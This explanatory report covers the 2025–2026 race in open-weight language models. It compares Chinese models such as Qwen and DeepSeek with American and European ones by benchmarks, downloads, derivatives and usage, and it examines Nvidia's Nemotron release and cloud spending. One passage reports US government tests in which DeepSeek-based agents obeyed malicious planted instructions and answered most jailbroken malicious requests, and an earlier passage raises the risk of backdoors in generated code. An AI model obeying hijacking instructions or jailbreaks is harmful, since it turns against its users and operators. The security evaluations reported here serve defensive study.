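# Nvidia as a Western counterweight to Chinese dominance of open-weight AI in 2026

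## What is an open-weight model, and why were few strong ones coming from American companies?

In March 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most large AI models, released Nemotron 3 Super, a language model that anyone may download and use. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, a financial filing showed that the company also planned to spend $26 billion over five years on such models. Commentators saw the release and the spending plan as a Western answer to China. At the time, the strongest downloadable models came mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, while the best-known American developers sold access to their models over the internet and kept the models private. A Western counterweight would be a supply of downloadable models from the United States or its allies that are good enough that users need not depend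 on Chinese ones.

### What a company hands over when it releases weights

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the maker must also publish the architecture, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the word-sized pieces, or tokens, that the model reads) and enough code to run the model on any input. A user who has all of these can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, while a chatbot user sees only the finished reply.

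A closed model stays on its maker's computers. Customers send it text through an app, or through an API that lets their own software send it, and get text back. They cannot see how the reply is produced, which may involve several models and some filtering of both the input and the output. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 all work this way. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, meaning train it further on their own examples, but only through its service, and they never receive a copy of the resulting model.

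With the weights, a hospital can run a model on its own machines so that patient records never reach a third party, a law firm can fine-tune it for drafting, and researchers can examine it for flaws without asking permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are public. This protects users when a company stops supporting a model. Mistral, a French AI company, declared its Large 3 model deprecated on October 31, 2026 and, in the documentation page *Mistral Large 3* (2025), pointed customers to a successor, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using the old one. It also means that the maker of a flawed or dangerous model cannot withdraw it or force anyone to install a fix.

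Even when a model's weights are free, running it costs money. A model with a billion parameters fits on a phone, but one with several hundred billion needs a server full of expensive chips. Most large open-weight models reduce this cost with a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Their number largely determines the computation per token, although the machine must still keep the whole model in memory.

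Licenses also differ. Two standard ones, Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use, change and redistribute a model with few restrictions. Others attach more conditions. For example, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI asks for visible credit from any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

People often call all open-weight models "open source", but the term is inaccurate for most of them because their makers publish the weights and withhold the training data and code. A fully open model includes all three. The standard example is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that includes every stage of training, every intermediate version and every piece of data. *Instella* (2025) points out that without the data, outsiders cannot reproduce a model and struggle to check whether its training text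 included test questions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, compromised on AI by accepting a sufficiently detailed description of the data in place of the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls that compromise contested and classifies DeepSeek's best-known model as open-weight only.

Undisclosed training data also limits what a company can learn by inspecting a model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the Olmo team, argued in May 2025 that people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Chinese open-weight models because they come from China, even on machines that send nothing out. Discussing Lambert's argument, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) attributed the problem to the secrecy of the training data, which leaves a company unable to rule out that the model will insert a backdoor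 into code it writes, even if the company has all the weights. These companies are the natural customers for a Western alternative.

### How the lead passed from Meta to Chinese labs

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, led at first. It began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and for a while they were the models people thought of as open, including in China, though purists never accepted them as open source because their license was too restrictive. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese labs were caught unprepared by American limits on chip exports in October 2022 and by ChatGPT a month later, and built their first models on Llama and its architecture.

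They did not rely on it for long. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, introduced its first Qwen model in April 2023 and had reached Qwen2.5 by September 2024. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, released its second and third main models in May and December 2024, but few people outside the field noticed.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, though newer models have long since overtaken it. Investors, suddenly unsure how much hardware good AI required, sold Nvidia's shares, and the company lost more market value in a day than any other in American stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that users took to R1 and its predecessor V3 because they were free, adaptable, cheap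 to run, and good enough for many purposes, if not the best at all of them. DeepSeek also published smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, a technique called distillation. It built some of these on Llama 3 and the rest on Qwen2.5.

Other Chinese companies followed within months:

- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with money from Alibaba and the internet company Tencent, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its strengths were coding and the use of software tools.
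- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University, released GLM-4.5 the same month. The US Commerce Department had put the company on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, in January.
- MiniMax, which later raised $619 million by listing in Hong Kong, built models for long tasks with many steps. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives their size as 230 billion parameters, ten billion of them active.

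Even the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal defenders of closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. According to Lambert, some labs that now publish first-rate models started work on them only after DeepSeek's success, and many took about six months to roughly match the best open models.

Alibaba and DeepSeek also loosened their licenses over the same period. Alibaba had limited two sizes of Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. Qwen3 came out under Apache 2.0 and R1 under MIT, which made them easier for a corporate lawyer to approve than Llama. In September 2025 Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

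According to Meinhardt and colleagues, labs release open-weight models partly to earn standing among researchers and partly in the hope that many users will later pay for something else, such as Alibaba's cloud services. They add that nobody yet knows how well this pays. The Chinese state encourages openness, though more by creating favorable conditions than by funding open-weight developers directly. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no state support.

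### The reasons the American companies gave

American labs had less reason to release their weights. Luong's explanation is that they had bet on larger models trained with more data and computing power. When a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, its advantage lies in its training methods and data, and keeping the weights private helps protect both. Customers also gave the labs little reason to reconsider. The Decoder noted in March 2026 that Western industry had not broadly adopted Chinese open models, and that the trend favored closed ones from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

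Anthropic offered no open model. Google kept Gemini closed and released a smaller family, Gemma, for download. Meta and OpenAI had more reason to explain their approach to open models, because Meta had championed openness and OpenAI's name implied it.

On Meta's earnings call on July 30, 2025, an analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, whether his thinking on open source had changed (Meta, 2025). Zuckerberg said it had not particularly, and that Meta would continue to release some models and hold back others, as it always had. He then gave two reasons for caution. Some models had grown too large for many outsiders to use practically, so he wondered whether releasing them would mainly help competitors. He also said that new kinds of safety concerns would arise as AI approached superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta published the same day, he gave only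 the safety reason, writing that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The point about size is weaker than it sounds, because a customer who cannot run an enormous model can rent access to it from a hosting company. Moonshot had also released a model with a trillion parameters nineteen days before the call. The worry about competitors still holds, since large rivals are the users who could run such a model themselves.

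Later reporting suggested a plainer commercial motive, one that Zuckerberg had not mentioned. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited unnamed people who knew of the plans: Meta's next model, codenamed Avocado, might be closed so that the company could sell access to it. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* summarized another part of the same report, that the open approach had lost support inside Meta after Llama 4 performed disappointingly. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* was careful to note that both Bloomberg and CNBC had said only that the model "could" be proprietary. So in March 2026 Meta had neither renounced open weights nor promised any more of its best work, and nobody outside could plan around it. (It later chose a mixture, with closed models first and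 open versions to follow, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*.)

OpenAI was moving slightly toward open weights. It had released no open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. After R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on this issue. That spring its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the change to customer demand, saying that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialized tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

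On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 license (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI said that open models would complement its hosted ones and help organizations that cannot afford proprietary systems, and that American-made weights would expand "democratic AI rails". Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, also read the release as a response to Chinese competition and noted that OpenAI had declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen.

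OpenAI revealed little of what it knew when it released gpt-oss-120b. In the company's own tests, the model came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, in the same month that observers expected GPT-5. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Goldman, said that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components so that the release could be useful without leaking anything from its best systems. This was a sensible way to protect its business, but it meant that the leading American open-weight model of 2025 was not intended to be as good as OpenAI could make it.

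WIRED's March 2026 report on Nvidia's plans added a second complaint, that gpt-oss was hard to modify. OpenAI had called the models "entirely customizable", and they can literally be modified. OpenAI itself fine-tuned the larger one on biology and cybersecurity data to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The complaint is about how well ordinary fine-tuning works. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* predicted that it would work poorly, arguing that the later stages of training had damaged the model's general abilities and left it unreliable on slightly unfamiliar input. The commenter made this prediction in the first days after release, without a fine-tuning experiment to support it. Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who wrote the post, could not see what people would use the models for, apart from distilling them into Chinese ones, but warned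 that many early testers had set them up wrongly. The commenter doubted the models would be useful even for distillation, because Qwen already had an open model that matched gpt-oss where it was strong and did better elsewhere.

### The smaller Western suppliers

Several other Western organizations were releasing weights by March 2026, most prominently Mistral. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced Large 3 and three small models, all under the Apache 2.0 license. Two days later, on December 4, Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b were the only non-Chinese models among the top 25 open ones on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Large 3 is not fully open. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about the model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

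In the United States, Ai2 had the most open models of any size, and Olmo 3 came near Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on reasoning tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. But it came in only two sizes, the larger with 32 billion parameters. Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup, built a much larger model with two other young companies, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. VentureBeat counted Arcee among the very few American companies that trained language models from scratch and released them. Arcee also published a version of the model from before it was trained to follow instructions, which researchers seldom get to see at that size.

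The table lists these alongside the main Chinese releases of 2025. The Chinese figures come from Meinhardt and colleagues, and the others come from the makers.

| Model | Maker | Released | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Qwen3, largest | Alibaba (China) | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
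| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai (China) | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Olmo 3, largest | Ai2 (US) | late 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI (US) | January 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion |

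A model's size partly reflects how much its developer was willing to spend, though it is a poor guide to quality. The only American model here comparable in size to the larger Chinese ones came from a startup, while OpenAI, which could have spent far more, released a model that fits on one chip.

In May 2025, Lambert wrote that without DeepSeek and Qwen, the top tier consisted of Llama and Gemma, whose licenses were strict enough to put off many IT departments. He thought this left a large opportunity for permissively licensed models from the tier below. He named Olmo (admitting his bias), Microsoft's Phi, Mistral and, with some surprise, IBM, but did not mention Nvidia.

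## How large was the Chinese lead, and by which measure?

By early 2026 Chinese companies led American ones in open-weight models on all four of the usual measures: benchmark scores, downloads, derivative models (those made by further training or compressing a released model) and tokens processed in real use. The lead was modest on benchmarks and very large in derivatives and tokens. The best closed American models still scored higher than China's open ones, and American companies spent most of their money on closed models.

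Many of the adoption figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026, using data from Hugging Face and several other services. Lambert runs the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, so he has a reason to stress the Chinese lead. But he and Brand publish their list of models and discuss the flaws in their data, and other researchers' counts also show a Chinese lead.

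### Benchmark scores

Lambert and Brand tracked the best open model from each region on two leaderboards. On Arena, the user-voted leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, DeepSeek V3 overtook the best American open model in December 2024, and the Chinese lead had grown by January 2026. On the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis computes from several benchmarks, the best Chinese open model scored 68.4 in January 2026, four times the level 18 months earlier. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese lead was much smaller in quality than in adoption. They explain that people tend to choose the best open model, so a slight edge can attract most users.

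Luong gives a much lower Intelligence Index score for the same month, 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The two figures almost certainly come from different versions of the index, whose benchmarks change, so comparing them would be a mistake. Luong also reports that Kimi K2.5 tied with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 at about a quarter of the price, which suggests that Chinese labs had caught up with the closed American models too.

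US government tests suggest that American models were ahead of Chinese ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs these tests. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks.

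NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) is more useful for comparing open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects, Kimi solved 56.2% and gpt-oss solved 42.6%. gpt-oss scored higher only on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, by 49.5% to 40.0%. Kimi K2 has more than eight times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model, so some of its advantage may come from size. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 beat Kimi on seven of the eight benchmarks.

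By spring 2026, estimates differed on how far Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) puts the model about eight months behind the best American ones, roughly level with GPT-5. On DeepSeek's own figures, the gap would be about two months. Some of the scores behind the disagreement are below. The first three benchmarks are public, while at least some of the questions in the last two are private. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning.

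| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics (public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5 by at most seven points on the public tests and by more than thirty on the private ones. This may be partly because all three models score near the top of the older tests, which leaves little room for a gap to show. Developers also choose which results to publish, and they can train for public questions. The Decoder also wrote in March that newer benchmarks often revealed a larger gap to the best Western models than the older ones that every company optimizes for.

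To turn such scores into months, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and finds the values that best fit all the results. It then checks when American models reached the same ability as a given Chinese model. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high.

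CAISI is not neutral. Its September 2025 announcement quoted the Secretary of Commerce saying that "American AI dominates". Still, it committed to its list of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 and published results that favored the Chinese model. In September it had found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35% less, but in May it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks.

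CAISI also tested for security problems and censorship. In the September tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. This hijacking result is the most worrying one for a company that wants to run agents, but because the comparison was with frontier models, it does not show that a typical American open model would be safer. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives. Censorship can depend on the language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST later found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the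 other Chinese open models it had tested.

### Downloads

Hugging Face counts a download when a person or program requests a model's files. By Lambert and Brand's tally, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. In March 2026 the cumulative totals were 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe.

Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total. The other Chinese labs together have about 208 million, less than half the total for Meta's aging Llama family. Qwen was also growing fastest. Its monthly downloads rose from 87.5 million in December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026, a month boosted by the release of Qwen3.5. The next eight major developers together had 71.2 million that month. Nvidia's Nemotron models had accumulated 30.7 million between August 2025 and late March 2026, the most of any newer American entrant.

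About three quarters of the downloads in the study were of small models, those with fewer than ten billion parameters. In February, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b led with 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as the runner-up, which was also Western. Above 250 billion, DeepSeek-R1 was ahead of the largest Llama by 24.8 million to 20.6 million. NIST found that even Kimi K2 Thinking, a strong Chinese model, had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in the same period after its release.

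Some downloads are automated. Software companies run tests that repeatedly download a model, usually a small one because it loads quickly. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads a tiny Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test it, though hardly anyone uses that model otherwise. Download counts also miss some use. A company may download a model from Hugging Face once and copy it to a thousand servers, and many users get their models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

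In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues tried to remove the automated traffic. They used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and for their main comparisons ignored downloads of models more than a year old. In the last year of the data, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%, a lead of 1.3 percentage points.

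This lead is much smaller than the one in *The ATOM Report*, where Chinese models have 56% of the total and American ones 36%. One reason is that the logs stop just when Qwen's growth was accelerating. Another is that they include models for images, speech and video. But the biggest difference is that about 58% of the downloads were credited to individuals and online groups with no assigned country. Many of these groups repackage other people's models, and one of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads. China's share therefore leaves out compressed copies of Qwen downloaded from such groups.

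Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41% in its own March report. The American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. China leads in all three counts, by between one and about twenty points.

### Derivative models

Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a file, so it is better evidence that someone chose the model deliberately. Lambert and Brand identified derivatives through a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only converted to run on their own computers. Chinese models were the parents of 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the European share, which was almost entirely Mistral's, fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

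Qwen accounts for even more of the Chinese lead in derivatives than in downloads. It alone had a 69% share in February 2026, leaving about one percentage point for DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese developers. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives and found that Alibaba had more than Google and Meta combined.

Some of those derivatives come from Chinese companies building on one another's work. Luong notes that the most downloaded model with more than three billion parameters in late 2025 was a video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had fine-tuned from Qwen. Many others are experiments that almost nobody uses, since about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. The count also excludes models that companies fine-tune on their own data and keep private, which is probably what most companies do.

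### Tokens processed in real use

The best public data on use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models, open and closed. Among open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. They had figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so the share may be somewhat inaccurate for labs whose users are spread over many models.

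Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also counted closed models in *State of AI*. They analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the year to November 2025, and could see which model handled each request but not the text. Closed models from outside China had about 70% of weekly tokens on average. Chinese open models averaged 13.0%, slightly less than the 13.7% for open models from everywhere else, but their share grew quickly and came close to 30% in some weeks.

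The 72.7% and 13.0% figures are compatible because the first is Chinese models' share of open-model traffic and the second is their share of all traffic, averaged over a year in which their use started near zero. Open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. If Chinese models handled about 70% of that third, they had a little under a quarter of all traffic.

OpenRouter's users are not typical, however. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere. A bank that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and a company running Qwen on its own machines does not need OpenRouter. More than half of the usage came from outside the United States, and a surprising amount of it was creative role-play.

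Shares on OpenRouter can also change quickly. A model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero in the first seven months of 2025. Switching models on a marketplace takes little work, so a good American release could win back users there much faster than it could displace Qwen as the default starting point for derivative models.

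### Were Western companies building on Chinese models?

Two accounts of Nvidia's plans in March 2026 seem to disagree about how widely Chinese models were used. WIRED wrote that many startups and researchers were building on them, while The Decoder wrote that Western industry had not broadly adopted them.

The derivative counts support WIRED's claim well for researchers and independent developers, but the evidence on startups is weaker. Luong quotes an Andreessen Horowitz partner's rough estimate that 80% of American startups use Chinese base models. This is one investor's impression, and if it refers to all startups, it is hard to reconcile with any of the spending data. It would be more believable as a share of startups that build on open models. Luong's other example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots but is no longer really a startup.

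Survey evidence supports The Decoder's claim. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the business market for access to language models. All other suppliers, including Meta, Mistral and the Chinese labs, shared the remaining 12%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which had the largest share, 40%. Menlo's survey earlier that year found that open models had fallen from 19% to 13% of companies' AI workloads in six months, despite a string of Chinese releases. TechBriefly (2025), summarizing those results, said that open models still performed worse than the best closed ones and that Western businesses were wary of Chinese models. Companies also seldom switch suppliers. Only 11% of teams had done so in the previous year, according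 to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, is another source of spending data. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 4.5% of Ramp customers that paid for AI in January 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models.

All of these spending figures understate open models somewhat. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers pays no one for access, and Menlo's shares approximate dollars, so cheap models count for less than their use would suggest. But only an enormous amount of uncounted use would overturn closed models' 88% share. Both accounts were probably right in March 2026 because they describe different groups: Chinese models were the usual choice for people who wanted to modify a model, while most large Western companies did not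 want to and paid for a closed service.

The Decoder's claim began to go out of date within months. By July, Ramp's figure had risen to 6.1%, and in August Thomson Reuters moved some document-review work from Claude to a model it had adapted from Qwen. However, Ramp's economist said this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The departures from the Qwen team

Much of the Chinese lead came from Qwen, so it depended heavily on one team at Alibaba, which began to lose its leaders in early 2026. The head of its coding models left for Meta in January. On March 4, two days after the team released four small Qwen3.5 models, its technical lead, Lin Junyang, announced on social media that he was stepping down. He was the third senior person to leave that year (Zhang, 2026, *Qwen AI Head Quits*). The head of post-training, Yu Bowen, left the same day (Geopolitechs, *Inside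 the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead*).

Alibaba gave no explanation at first. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, repeated an unconfirmed report that a reorganization had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge. A source quoted by Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, blamed Alibaba's habit of having teams compete on the same project. Both explanations may well refer to the same dispute.

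Willison hoped that Qwen3.5 would not be the team's last open model family. One investor, quoted in KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, thought that losing the whole group would set Qwen back by at least six months to a year. An earlier departure gave some reason to be less gloomy. A Caixin Global (2026) timeline, which the outlet labels as AI-generated, lists a previous technical head's move to ByteDance in 2024, and Qwen's greatest growth came after that.

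The departures seriously threatened the supply of small models, where Qwen had no close rival. They mattered less for the largest models, which several Chinese companies were making. DeepSeek had released V4 by April. In August, Nolan, citing Hugging Face, reported that a Chinese lab had produced the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026.

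## What did Nvidia announce in March 2026, and why was it called a counterweight?

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super on March 11, 2026, a week after the Qwen team's technical lead left. The same day, WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open-weight models. Five days later, Nvidia announced a coalition of AI companies that would help it build the next generation of Nemotron. The $26 billion is a commitment to rent cloud computing for research in general and for one of Nvidia's own services, and Nvidia does not seem to have published how much of it will go to open models. The idea that Nvidia was answering China came mostly from commentators.

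### The model and the coalition

Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Nvidia designed it for agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. On the model's download page, Nvidia (2026) describes Nemotron as a family with "open weights, training data, and recipes". Super was the second of three planned models. The smallest, Nano, had come out in December 2025. The largest, Ultra, had not yet been released, though The Decoder reported that Nvidia had already pretrained a model with 550 billion parameters, presumably Ultra.

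Nvidia had been expanding this work for at least a year. Lambert, who works on the competing Olmo models, called the expansion one of the big stories of 2025. In his introduction to *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, a February 2026 Interconnects interview, he put the technical staff at more than 500.

*Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Super the first open-weight leader from the United States since Meta's Llama 4. That is generous, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had come out in between and Super only narrowly outscored it on the Intelligence Index. Super also scored below a Qwen3.5 model of about the same size, though it did lead its size class in speed.

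On March 16, at its GTC conference, Nvidia (2026) launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight members. In the first project, Nvidia and Mistral would develop a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. They would train it on Nvidia's cloud service, release it openly and use it as the foundation for the Nemotron 4 family. The other members would mainly help with the later stages of training.

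| Member | Known for | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Language models | Co-develops the base model |
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Skills in handling more than text |
| Cursor | A coding tool | Test data and requirements from real use |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Tool use and long tasks |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience in developing models |
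| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Models for Indian languages | Language and voice expertise |
| Thinking Machines Lab | A service for fine-tuning models | Collaboration on data |

The coalition's promises were vague. Nvidia gave no size, budget or release date for the joint model, and wrote only that members "may contribute" their expertise. The term "Western" fits the group only loosely, since it includes an Indian company and Nvidia called the coalition global.

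Mistral's role makes the coalition more credible because Mistral had already trained a model with 675 billion parameters. But Mistral was also the most prominent Western supplier before the coalition existed, so the coalition adds less than it appears to. If the joint model replaces one that Mistral would have trained alone, Western users get a better-funded model but no extra one.

### What the $26 billion was for

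The figure comes from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its report to American regulators for the quarter ending October 26, 2025. A note on commitments, meaning payments Nvidia had already agreed to make, lists $26 billion of multi-year cloud service agreements. Nvidia expected to use them for "our research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's service for renting out computing on its own chips, many of them in other companies' data centers. The note does not mention Nemotron, open-weight models or model training.

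Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells most of them to other companies, including cloud providers. When it wants a large cluster for itself, it often rents time on one from a customer. When the filing came out in November 2025, Techstrong.it described the money as rent for servers that Nvidia needed for its internal projects, and expected the company to become one of the world's largest buyers of cloud infrastructure.

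Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, and it gave this schedule of payments:

| Fiscal year | Approximate dates | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, last quarter | November 2025 to January 2026 | $1 billion |
| 2027 | February 2026 to January 2027 | $6 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $6 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $5 billion |
| 2030 | February 2029 to January 2030 | $4 billion |
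| 2031 and later | From February 2030 | $4 billion |

Techstrong.it counted six years of payments and the March reports counted five, probably because the first payment was due before March. Neither number is exact, since the last row has no end date.

The total can also shrink. Nvidia noted that it will owe less if the cloud providers reduce or end some of the capacity, or sell it to someone else. In one known deal of this kind, Nvidia agreed to buy whatever data center capacity CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, fails to sell to other customers up to April 2032, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave’s unused cloud capacity*. Such a deal protects CoreWeave's income at least as much as it gives Nvidia's researchers somewhere to train models. It is unclear whether the $26 billion includes this agreement, but it shows why we can't assume that every dollar of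 cloud commitments pays for research.

Nvidia's cloud commitments had also been growing before anyone connected them with open models. They rose from $3.5 billion to nearly $9 billion, an increase that Gardizy's *Nvidia’s Cloud Spending Soars, as It Looks Beyond Chips* linked to the expansion of DGX Cloud. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, the commitments stood at $12.6 billion in July 2025 and doubled to $26.0 billion the following quarter.

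The figure was one quarter out of date by the time WIRED published its report. Nvidia had raised it to $27.0 billion in its February *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. It now attributed the agreements to "the growing needs of our research and development efforts" and no longer mentioned DGX Cloud. This change somewhat supports WIRED's interpretation because it suggests that research had become the main use. But research at Nvidia includes designing chips, networking equipment, and software for robots and self-driving cars.

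The best evidence for the stronger claim is The Decoder's report that Nvidia executives confirmed the plans to WIRED's Will Knight. Executives know how they intend to use their servers, which financial accounts seldom show. However, the statements The Decoder quotes are about why Nvidia builds open models, and none includes a dollar figure. The executives may have confirmed that Nvidia was investing heavily in open models without confirming that all $26 billion was for them.

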